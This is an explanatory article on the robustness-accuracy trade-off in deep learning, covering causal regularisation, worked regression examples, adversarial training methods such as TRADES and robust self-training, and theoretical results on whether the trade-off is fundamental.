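# The robustness-accuracy trade-off in deep learning and the case for causal regularisation

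## Accuracy, robustness and what a trade-off between them means

Machine learning methods that help a model keep predicting well on changed data often make it less accurate on unchanged data. This pattern is called the robustness-accuracy trade-off. Much of the evidence comes from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large collections of examples, but the pattern also appears in a regression with two inputs. Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Some try to avoid it with causal regularisation, a group of methods that draw on causal inference, the study of which variables produce which. These methods add to the training objective a penalty on dependence that varies from one setting to another. Whether they reduce the loss of accuracy depends a good deal on what counts as accuracy and which changes the model has to handle.

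### Risk, accuracy and environments

A predictor takes inputs X, such as the pixels of a photograph or a patient's test results, and predicts a target Y. A loss function scores each prediction, for example by its squared difference from the true value, or as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on a specified distribution of cases, R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]. When the loss counts wrong labels, accuracy equals one minus risk. When the target is numerical, predictions aren't counted as right or wrong, so high accuracy means low risk.

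Accuracy depends on the distribution on which it is measured. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new data from the same distribution as the training data. The data must be new because a model could memorise its training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution. A distribution shift is a change in the joint distribution of inputs and target between training and use.

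We cannot compute risk directly because we do not have the whole distribution. Ordinary training therefore picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With enough independent examples from one distribution, suitable learning algorithms provably approach the lowest achievable risk on that distribution, but the proof does not cover other distributions. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) recall this convergence result in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, their review of the links between causality and machine learning.

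An environment is one setting, such as a hospital or a year, with its own data distribution. Real data usually come from several environments. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of records from ten countries, where the environments that matter later include all the countries that were not sampled. In his second example, economic data are divided into blocks of time, and the environments that matter later include future periods. The worst-case risk of a predictor is its highest risk over a stated set of distributions. Ranking predictors by worst-case risk may well give a different order from ranking them by average loss.

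ERM does not use information about which environment each training example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical set of cow photographs from two countries, with green pasture behind 80 per cent of the cows in one country and 90 per cent in the other. This difference suggests that the background is an unreliable guide. Pooling and shuffling the photographs before training, as is common practice, discards that information.

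Robustness is less precisely defined than accuracy. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it as bounded loss across a family of environments, which is close to low worst-case risk. Others use it to mean a small drop in accuracy from the standard test to a shifted one. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, describe two hypothetical models whose ranking depends on which meaning is used. The first scores 80 per cent on the standard test and 75 per cent after the shift; the second scores 90 and 76. They would call the first more robust because its accuracy drops less. But the second is more accurate on both tests, so anyone who had to deploy one of them would choose it. A small drop alone is a poor reason to prefer a model, so a claim about robustness should come with both scores.

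### Three kinds of change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a particular model fail. For images, the usual rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most a small amount, too little for a person to notice. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) define robust error as the expected loss when every input undergoes the worst change in a permitted set of changes that leave the true target the same. Which change is worst depends on the model, so the distribution of altered inputs does too.

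Taori and colleagues use the term "natural shift" only for test sets of unmodified images that differ from the training images because they were collected differently, with other lighting, scenes or types of object. No attacker or formula produces these differences, and no one can write down exactly what changed. This makes natural shifts harder to study than pixel-level changes. It is also why, in their tests, robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best.

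When a spurious correlation shifts, one identifiable link between an input and the target weakens, vanishes or reverses. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, the token helped predict the diagnosis, and the classifier had learned little about pneumonia itself. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not remove these shortcuts, because systematic biases persist even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

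The categories overlap. For example, moving to a new hospital is a natural shift, but the meaning of the token may change along with the scanners and patients. The categories differ in what an engineer knows beforehand, which may be a bound on the size of the change, which link may break, or neither. A method that needs either piece of knowledge gives no assurance where the engineer lacks it.

### Causes, effects and interventions

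Suppose someone wants to estimate rainfall in a town from the air pressure and the number of open umbrellas in the main street. Both readings help, but air pressure is a cause of the rain and open umbrellas are an effect of it. A table of past readings does not show this difference by itself.

A structural causal model makes the difference explicit with a set of equations that describe how each variable is produced from its direct causes and noise. Schölkopf and colleagues write each equation as an assignment, Xi := fi(PAi, Ui), where PAi are the direct causes, or parents, of Xi and Ui is everything unexplained. Here, pressure and noise determine whether it rains, and rain and noise determine whether umbrellas are open. Each assignment runs only from causes to effect. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that closing umbrellas will not stop the rain, even though open umbrellas suggest that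 it is raining.

An intervention changes one or more of these equations and leaves the others as they were. If the town council bans umbrellas, it fixes their number at zero, which is a hard intervention. If a shop hands out free umbrellas on a sunny day, it changes the umbrella equation without fixing the number, which is a soft intervention. In both cases rain still depends on pressure as before, but the number of umbrellas is no longer related to rain in the same way.

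The causal parents of a target are its direct causes. In this model, rain has one, the pressure. The umbrella count is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which is an input that predicts the target in training through a relation that can change elsewhere. A spurious feature can still be useful, as umbrellas are a very good sign of rain as long as people open them for the usual reason. It also doesn't have to be an effect of the target. For example, grass appears in a picture of a cow because of where farmers keep cattle.

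An invariant predictor has the same relation to the target in every environment. Bühlmann shows that the target's causal parents supply such a predictor if no environment changes the target's own equation, including its noise, and he traces this insight to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. It holds because the distribution of the target given its parents depends only on that equation and noise. The result therefore depends on both staying the same across environments, which does not always happen.

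### A worked example with two inputs

Let X1 stand for the pressure reading (with its sign flipped, so that high values mean rain), Y for rainfall and X2 for umbrellas, each measured as a departure from its average:

Y = X1 + N

X2 = Y + M + A

X1, N and M are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A represents outside interference with the umbrellas and is always 0 in the training data. The loss is the squared error. Arjovsky and colleagues use almost the same system to motivate their method, and the weights below are theirs with the noise variance set to 1.

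The reading X1 leaves N unexplained, so we need to estimate N. In training, X2 − X1 = N + M. The two noises contribute equally to this difference, so the best linear estimate of N is half of it. (If the noises are Gaussian, no nonlinear predictor does better.) The prediction is then X1 + 0.5(X2 − X1), or 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2. Its error is 0.5(N − M), with variance 0.25 × 2, so its risk is 0.5. The causal predictor, X1 alone, has error N and risk 1.

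Ignoring the umbrellas thus doubles the training risk. The umbrellas are even a better single predictor than the pressure, since the best predictor from X2 alone has weight 2/3 and risk 2/3. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, note more generally that adding effects of the target to its causes can improve prediction when the model is used on the same distribution it was trained on. Given enough data, ERM will find this improvement, and the training data contain no evidence against using it.

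Suppose that A varies in use, independently of everything else, with mean 0 and variance v. The mixed predictor's error becomes 0.5(N − M − A), and its risk rises to 0.5 + v/4. The causal predictor's error is still N.

| Variance v of A in use | Risk of 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 | Risk of X1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in training) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |

The causal predictor has the lower loss only when v exceeds 2, meaning the interference has more than twice the variance of the ordinary noise in the umbrella count. At v = 1, the mixed predictor's loss is 50% higher than in training but still lower than the causal predictor's. The mixed predictor is therefore less steady but still better, like the second model in the pair from Taori and colleagues.

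As v grows, the mixed predictor's risk grows without limit. Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, establish this for linear models in general. Under any shift that acts on the inputs and not directly on the target, the causal coefficients keep the same risk, and for every other set of coefficients some sequence of shifts drives the risk to infinity. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, a 2025 paper on *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, 

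reports a related pattern in trained models: accuracy falls further under intervention when the internal representation of the label depends more strongly on the representation of its effects.

Which predictor is more robust therefore depends on the set of shifts. If v can take any value, X1 has the lower worst-case risk. If v never exceeds 1, the mixed predictor does, at 0.75. Jakobsen and Peters describe least squares and the causal coefficients as the two ends of a spectrum. In their description, least squares is optimal when the set contains only the training distribution, and the causal coefficients are optimal when it contains every hard intervention on the inputs. Estimators in between are meant for shifts of limited strength.

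Changing the target's own equation reverses the ranking. Suppose rain comes to respond twice as strongly to pressure, so that Y = 2 X1 + N, while umbrella use responds to rain as before. The causal predictor's risk rises from 1 to 2, but the mixed predictor's rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, because umbrella use reflects the extra rain. Using only causal parents as predictors protects against changes elsewhere in the system, but an engineer who expects the target's equation itself to drift has a reason to include the target's effects too.

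The size of the conflict depends on how much the causes leave unexplained. If N has variance s instead of 1, the best guess at N is the fraction s/(1+s) of X2 − X1, and the training risks are s/(1+s) for the mixed predictor and s for the causal one. At s = 0.1 the risks are 0.091 and 0.1, and at s = 0.01 they are nearly equal. When pressure almost determines how much rain will fall, umbrellas add little information, so ignoring them barely raises the risk. At s = 10, one of the values in the training environments of Arjovsky and colleagues, the risks are 0.91 and 10, and a forecaster would need to fear a very damaging shift before choosing the causal predictor.

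### Where a trade-off comes from

When training a model for robustness lowers its ID accuracy, the drop alone doesn't reveal the cause. One possible cause is that the best predictors for the two distributions differ. In the rain example, the weights (0.5, 0.5) are best when v is 0, and the best weight on X2 shrinks towards zero as v grows. More training data would only make the estimates of the weights for the training distribution more precise. *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) isolates this cause by assuming full knowledge of the distribution, which removes finite-sample effects, and comparing the ordinary and adversarial risk of an arbitrary predictor. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) traces, for a two-class problem, the frontier along which neither risk can fall unless the other rises. This frontier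 applies to both deep networks and linear classifiers, whatever the size of the training set. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) contains an earlier proof of such a conflict.

Such a conflict can be tiny. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) examines two Gaussian classes and an attacker who can change each input coordinate by at most ε. Even for the worst-case parameters, the best robust classifier loses ordinary accuracy only in proportion to ε squared. For small ε, near-perfect accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible in theory. Practical algorithms rarely achieve both, so something other than the distributions must explain the rest of their loss.

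One possible cause of the trade-off is too little data. Raghunathan and colleagues construct a case in which some predictor makes no errors, with or without perturbation, yet extra training examples still do harm. For example, a target might depend on three inputs with true weights 1, 0 and some third number. A single training example in which only the third input is non-zero fixes the third weight. The training rule picks the smallest weights that fit, so it sets the other two to 0. Adding a correct example with inputs 1, 1 and 0 forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest choice is 0.5 for each. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the second input has more than three times the variance of the first, the error on new data goes up, even though both training examples are correct. One further example that separates the two weights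 would remove the error.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in ordinary error between adversarial and standard training narrowed as the labelled training set grew. They take this as a sign that the gap could disappear with unlimited data, which is a reasonable extrapolation. A shortage of data and a conflict between the distributions can also occur together. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified networks that classify from worked examples in their input. Their trade-off persists even with infinitely many training tasks and worked examples. The networks also need only one worked example to come within a fixed distance of the best ordinary error, but to come as close to the best robust error they need a number that grows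 with the square root of the input dimension.

The remaining source is a limited model class or training method. A class of simple functions may contain a good predictor for each distribution but none that is good for both. More data will not help in that case, but a richer class will. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this explains much in deep learning, where networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels. Even with a flexible class, training can fail to find a good predictor that the class contains. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic", which implies that it comes from the methods used.

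Here, a trade-off is "fundamental" only if the best predictors themselves conflict, so that it would remain even for someone who knew both distributions exactly and could compute any function of the available inputs. Whether a trade-off is fundamental therefore depends on which inputs are available. If the forecaster in the rain example could also observe A, the number of umbrellas the shop gave away, then 0.5 X1 + 0.5(X2 − A) would have risk 0.5 in training and under every shift in A. This would remove the fundamental conflict and leave only a shortage of data, since A never varies in training and the forecaster could not estimate its weight from the records.

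Better data or training can remove a trade-off caused by inadequate data or training, but not a fundamental one while the inputs stay the same. When the trade-off is fundamental, a method can only let its user choose how much ID accuracy to give up for protection against a stated set of shifts. In the rain example, the causal predictor's risk is 0.5 higher in training, but it stays at 1 however anyone interferes with the umbrellas.

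## Adversarial examples: a proof of conflict and the replies to it

Networks trained in the ordinary way classify most new photographs correctly but have almost no defence against adversarial perturbations. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10. It classified 92.2 per cent of new photographs correctly, but practically none when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Training against the attacker raised accuracy under attack to 41.9 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 79.6 per cent. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that for some data no classifier can avoid such a loss. Researchers who replied mostly accept the proof but dispute that photographs are data of that kind.

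In this literature, standard or clean accuracy means ID accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of new inputs that a model classifies correctly however an attacker alters them within a stated limit, usually written ε.

### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training replaces each example's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause:

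min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximisation simulates the attacker, using a search called projected gradient descent. Starting from a photograph, the algorithm takes several small steps on the pixels, each in a direction that raises the loss, and moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered photographs. The algorithm has to search for new perturbations at every update because the model has changed, which makes training much slower. The search can also miss the worst perturbation, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper estimate.

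The objective in TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, is the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs plus β times a penalty on how far the model's output moves when an attacker alters the input. Raising β gives stability more weight, possibly at the expense of accuracy. TRADES therefore lets users choose a point on the trade-off, whether or not the trade-off is fundamental.

The loss of standard accuracy from adversarial training depends heavily on the attacker's strength. In Tsipras and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell from 92.2 to 89.6 per cent when ε was 2/255, and to 86.5 per cent when it was 4/255. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training against perturbations of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) left standard accuracy at about 99.3 per cent and raised robust accuracy from 29 to 95 per cent.

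### A distribution on which the two accuracies conflict

The proof uses an artificial classification task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input, x1, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak inputs, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak input matches the label only 51 per cent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time. If p is 0.95, the average predicts the label much better than x1 does.

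An attacker who can move every input by up to ε = 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from each weak input and change its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9 per cent of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of x1, because that would take a move of more than 1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attacker. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent has at most 76 per cent. At 95 per cent standard accuracy, the limit is also 95 per cent, which a classifier that uses x1 alone reaches.

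The proof works because some attacked inputs are indistinguishable from unaltered inputs of the other class. Suppose y is +1, x1 is correctly +1, and the attacker has reversed the weak inputs. Then x1 points to +1 and the weak inputs point to −1. The inputs would have the same distribution if y were −1, there were no attack, and x1 happened to be wrong, so the classifier must respond the same way in both cases.

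Let A be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs when x1 is right, and B its error rate when x1 is wrong. Its overall error is pA + (1 − p)B, which is at most δ. The attack makes an input with x1 right look like an unaltered input of the opposite class with x1 wrong, so the classifier labels it correctly with probability B. Similarly, when x1 is wrong, the classifier is correct with probability A. Accuracy under this attack is therefore pB + (1 − p)A. Since p is at least one half, this is at most p/(1 − p) times pA + (1 − p)B, and therefore at most pδ/(1 − p).

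With 99 per cent standard accuracy, the classifier misclassifies 1 per cent of inputs. Inputs with a wrong x1 make up 5 per cent of the total. If all the errors fall on those inputs, B = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, or 19 per cent.

The argument holds for any kind of classifier, any amount of data and any computing time, so the theorem concerns a conflict between the best predictors themselves. However, the sturdy input must be imperfect, since with p = 1 a classifier could use x1 alone and lose no accuracy. The attacker must also be strong enough to reverse the weak inputs. If ε were 0.01 in the example, the average would still have mean 0.02y under attack and would be right 97.7 per cent of the time.

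Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier on this task with η at least 4/√d, ordinary training reaches more than 99 per cent standard accuracy but less than 1 per cent robust accuracy, while adversarial training reaches p on both. At p = 0.95, adversarial training therefore lowers standard accuracy by about five points and raises robust accuracy by about 94.

They looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a fairly robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. These results support the mechanism in linear classifiers of digits,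 but they are weaker evidence about deep networks, which can combine pixels in many other ways.

### Are the classes in photographs far enough apart?

In the theorem's distribution the two classes overlap, because any combination of weak inputs can occur with either label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that classes of photographs don't overlap in this way. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, where the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel. For such a distribution they construct a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class, and it is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. An input that moves by less than r stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so its assigned label doesn't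 change.

They then measured the distances in four image collections. These include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of the large ImageNet collection into a few broad classes.

| Collection | Closest pair of different classes, test to training set | Closest pair of different classes, within the training set | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
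| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance between images with different labels exceeds 2ε, excluding a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images (three of the 73,257 images in SVHN). Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the trade-off to current training methods.

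The measurements do not establish this. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the distribution in the Tsipras theorem, with its 10,000 weak inputs. Two examples from different classes differ in each weak input by a random amount with standard deviation 1.4, and the distance between them is the largest of these 10,000 differences. By a rough calculation, even the closest pair is more than 4 apart, while ε is 0.06. The sample would pass the separation test, yet no classifier for this distribution can be both highly accurate and robust. With thousands of inputs, any finite sample tends to look well separated, but the construction requires the whole distribution to be separated.

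Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements of samples do not establish that perfect accuracy on the distribution is possible. They reply that if close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets, accuracy and robustness on those sets should still be achievable. A classifier built using the test images could achieve both, but training has to find one without them.

A different argument for the same conclusion seems stronger. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that people cannot notice the perturbations, so a person is already a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection, replying that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people do not respond to. Human performance is thus good evidence against a large conflict in photographs that people classify well,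 but it doesn't show that a network could keep its last few points of accuracy under attack.

### Too little data, and unlabelled data as a remedy

If a classifier that is both robust and accurate exists, we still need to explain why training fails to find it. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortage of data and propose robust self-training as a remedy. This method first trains an ordinary model on the labelled examples and uses it to label many unlabelled inputs. It then trains a second model to be robust while staying close to the first model's labels on those inputs.

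Their three-input example from the previous section shows how this works. The first two true weights were 1 and 0. Ordinary training set both to 0, and an extra example that forced them to sum to 1 moved both to 0.5. The error on new data is the sum of the squared mistakes in the weights, each multiplied by its input's variance. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 4, ordinary training has error 1 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 1, and the extra example raises it to 1 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.25.

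Robust self-training also requires the weights to sum to 1. Among the pairs that do, it picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs differ least from those of the ordinary model. That pair is 0.8 and 0.2, and its error is 0.04 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.2. The unlabelled inputs helped because they showed that the second input varies more, so a mistake in its weight increases the error more.

The result holds for noiseless linear regression in general. The true weights fit every example, including the perturbed ones. Robust self-training moves the ordinary predictor to the nearest one that also fits them all, where distance is the difference in predictions. The set of such predictors is flat, so moving to its nearest point can't increase the distance to any other point in it, including the true predictor. Standard error therefore cannot rise. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019)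 reports that the method "mostly eliminates" the trade-off in a curve-fitting problem where the true function is a staircase. In that problem, a model trained on a few labels can label more points well enough by itself.

The proof assumes that some predictor is perfect with and without perturbation. It shows that a shortage of data can produce a trade-off and that unlabelled data can remove it, but it cannot establish whether such a predictor exists for photographs. On CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled photographs, Raghunathan and colleagues found that robust self-training had lower standard and robust error than plain adversarial training at every size of labelled training set. That comparison does not show whether robust self-training matches the standard accuracy of ordinary training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a version restricted to labelled data reached at most 85.5 per cent standard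 accuracy, compared with 93.8 per cent for ordinary training.

The evidence on dataset size is also mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 narrowed as the labelled set grew, as expected if the gap comes from a shortage of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it once the training set was large, which fits a conflict between the most accurate and the most robust predictors. Neither group could observe what happens with unlimited data.

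### Classifiers that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, considers a limited class of models. In his first construction, each of n inputs equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. A linear classifier that takes the sign of the inputs' sum is accurate. With n = 40,000, the sum has mean 800y and a standard deviation of about 200. An attacker who can move each input by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000, enough to reverse its sign in nearly every case.

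Every linear classifier is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations to some degree. Nakkiran proves that for linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, low error on unperturbed inputs implies high error under attack. But a classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 removes any such perturbation and keeps its full accuracy. The trade-off in this example therefore exists only among classifiers that are too simple to do this rounding.

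A second construction rules out the easy fix of rounding. One input encodes the label, but so faintly that an attacker can erase the signal. The remaining inputs determine the label through a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier reads the faint signal and makes no errors. A robust classifier also exists, but it has to compute the exponential-time function.

Nakkiran offers these as demonstrations that simplicity can cause the trade-off, but does not claim that it does so in photographs. One result on the MNIST digits fits his account. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network with TRADES. When they raised β from 1 to 6, the smaller network's standard accuracy fell from 99.3 to 97.5 per cent, and its robust accuracy also fell. The larger network's standard accuracy stayed at 99.6 per cent, while its robust accuracy rose from 98.1 to 98.7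 per cent.

### Exact trade-offs in linear models

Researchers can calculate the whole trade-off in linear models. Suppose Y = X + N, where X and N are independent normal variables with variance 1, and the prediction is wX. An attacker can move X by up to 0.5 in either direction. The attacker pushes the prediction away from Y, which adds 0.5w to the size of the error. Standard risk is lowest at w = 1, where it is 1 and the risk under attack is 2.05. Halving the weight raises the standard risk to 1.25 but lowers the risk under attack to 1.76, because a smaller weight limits how far the attacker can move the prediction. More data would not change these risks.

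*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020), by Javanmard and colleagues, derives exact limits on standard and robust risk for linear regression with many normally distributed inputs. It first characterises the best combinations of the two risks that any algorithm could reach with unlimited data. It then calculates what adversarial training achieves when the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The first result describes the conflict between the predictors that minimise each risk, and the second adds the effect of limited data. These effects can be separated because the model is simple enough to solve.

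*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) proves which weights are best for classification with and without an attacker. The two classes are normally distributed, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The best ordinary weights are Σ⁻¹μ, and the best robust weights are (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the attacker's strength. This has the same effect as adding variance τ to every direction, so inputs with little variance lose most of the extra weight they would otherwise get.

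Suppose a model has two independent inputs. The first has mean 1 and variance 1. The second has a smaller mean, 0.2, but is much more precise, with variance 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 20. If the attacker can move the pair by a total distance of 0.5, τ is about 0.85 and the robust weights are about 0.54 and 0.23.

| Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker (1, 20) | 98.7% | 1.3% |
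| Best against the attacker (0.54, 0.23) | 86.1% | 70.6% |

If all inputs were independent and had equal variance, both formulas would give the same direction, so there would be no trade-off. Here the conflict comes entirely from the difference in scale.

The simplified networks in this proof learn each new task only from worked examples in their input. After adversarial training on many tasks from a family, a single sufficiently deep network approaches the lowest possible robust error on every new task in that family as the number of examples grows. Training without an attacker doesn't achieve this, even with unlimited data. Standard accuracy still drops in this setting, even though neither the adversarial training method nor the model class falls short.

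### How far robustness moves the decision boundary

The most robust classifier may still differ only slightly from the one with the lowest ordinary error. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the two without limiting the complexity of the classifiers. They measure the greatest distance between the regions that the two assign to the same class. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most a constant times ε if the lowest-error classifier's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times the square root of ε if that boundary has corners.

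They call this distance geometric accuracy. It differs from the share of correct answers, but the two are related. Near the boundary both classes are almost equally likely, so moving the boundary slightly changes the expected error very little. If it moves by ε, the extra error is roughly proportional to ε², the rate that *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* found for two Gaussian classes.

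This result is compatible with the Tsipras theorem because their assumptions differ. Morris and colleagues fix a distribution and let the attacker become weak, and they require continuous densities that cross at a definite slope at the boundary. The Tsipras theorem applies only once the attacker can reverse the weak inputs, and its first input takes just two values. Morris and colleagues describe that theorem as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. Their bound depends on constants that vary with the distribution, so it doesn't establish whether 8/255 is a small perturbation for photographs.

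The bound extends to finite samples, but it needs at least about (1/ε) raised to 1.5 times the number of inputs in training examples. With ε = 0.1 and ten inputs, that is 10¹⁵ examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so for images the theorem describes what exists but does not guarantee that training on an available dataset will find it.

### What training methods lose in practice

Yang and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), measuring robust accuracy with a ten-step attack. Dropout, which appears in two rows, switches off random parts of a network during training to make it less likely to memorise examples.

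| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES, β = 3, with dropout | 86.4% | 49.0% |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% |

All four TRADES rows improve on adversarial training in both columns, and adding dropout at β = 6 raises both figures further. At least part of the accuracy lost under plain adversarial training was therefore avoidable. But the best standard accuracy among the robust models is still more than seven points below that of ordinary training.

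The adversarially trained network resisted attack on about 93 per cent of its training photographs but on only 43.5 per cent of new ones. It had enough capacity to fit the attacked training set, so its size can't be the main obstacle. Too little data or poorly suited training would produce this gap, but so could a true conflict between the classes, because a large network can memorise its training photographs even where the classes conflict.

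In *Robust Alignment* (April 2026), Wang, Ye and colleagues still described lost accuracy as a frequent result of adversarial training. They looked at training photographs so close to the decision boundary that even a very weak attack could push them across it. Reducing the perturbations on these photographs hardly changed the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction raised its standard accuracy. Standard adversarial training therefore loses some accuracy without gaining robustness. Reducing the perturbations on photographs further from the boundary, however, badly damaged robustness.

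Their own method uses weaker perturbations near the boundary and adds a penalty that encourages the network's output to change steadily as the input moves between altered versions of a photograph. They report better combinations of standard and robust accuracy than four common baselines and 14 other methods on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections. These improvements suggest that the training method is one source of the trade-off. Refuting a fundamental conflict would require a robust network that matches the standard accuracy of the best ordinary one.

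### When adversarial training strengthens a shortcut

A model that resists small pixel changes may still fail when the background or the camera changes. Taori and colleagues found at best a weak link between robustness to artificial changes and robustness to natural ones. Adversarial training can make these failures worse. In the two-input example above, it cut the weight on the small, precise input from 20 to 0.23, but cut the weight on the larger input only from 1 to 0.54. If the larger input is a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, the classifier now depends on it far more than on the precise one.

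Moayeri and colleagues described this conflict in 2022. According to *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), they found that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features when the total size of the attacker's change is limited. When the limit applies to each input separately, the effect appears if the spurious feature has a larger scale than the informative one.

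Wang, Pan and Wang look for the conditions under which the effect reverses. In their model, a core feature always agrees with the label, while a shortcut agrees with it in a fraction ζ of the training examples. Both features are normally distributed around a positive or negative mean. They train a linear classifier, perturb the training data once to mislead that classifier, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. The test data are balanced, so the shortcut does not help predict the label there.

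Averages show roughly why the outcome varies. Suppose the core feature has mean a when the label is positive and −a when it is negative. The shortcut has mean b or −b, depending on the sign of the attribute it indicates, which matches the label in a fraction ζ of the training examples. Averaged over the training data, the core feature points towards the label by a and the shortcut by (2ζ − 1)b. An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε can reduce both averages by ε. The table uses ε = 0.3.

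| Core mean a | Shortcut mean b | Agreement ζ | Shortcut signal relative to core, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.80 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The perturbation reduces the weaker signal by a larger proportion. With moderate bias, the weaker signal is usually the shortcut, so training on perturbed data reduces reliance on it. With extreme bias, the perturbation helps only if the core feature is easier to separate than the shortcut. Wang, Pan and Wang find the same pattern in a fuller analysis of the classifier's accuracy, and also when they use standard adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step.

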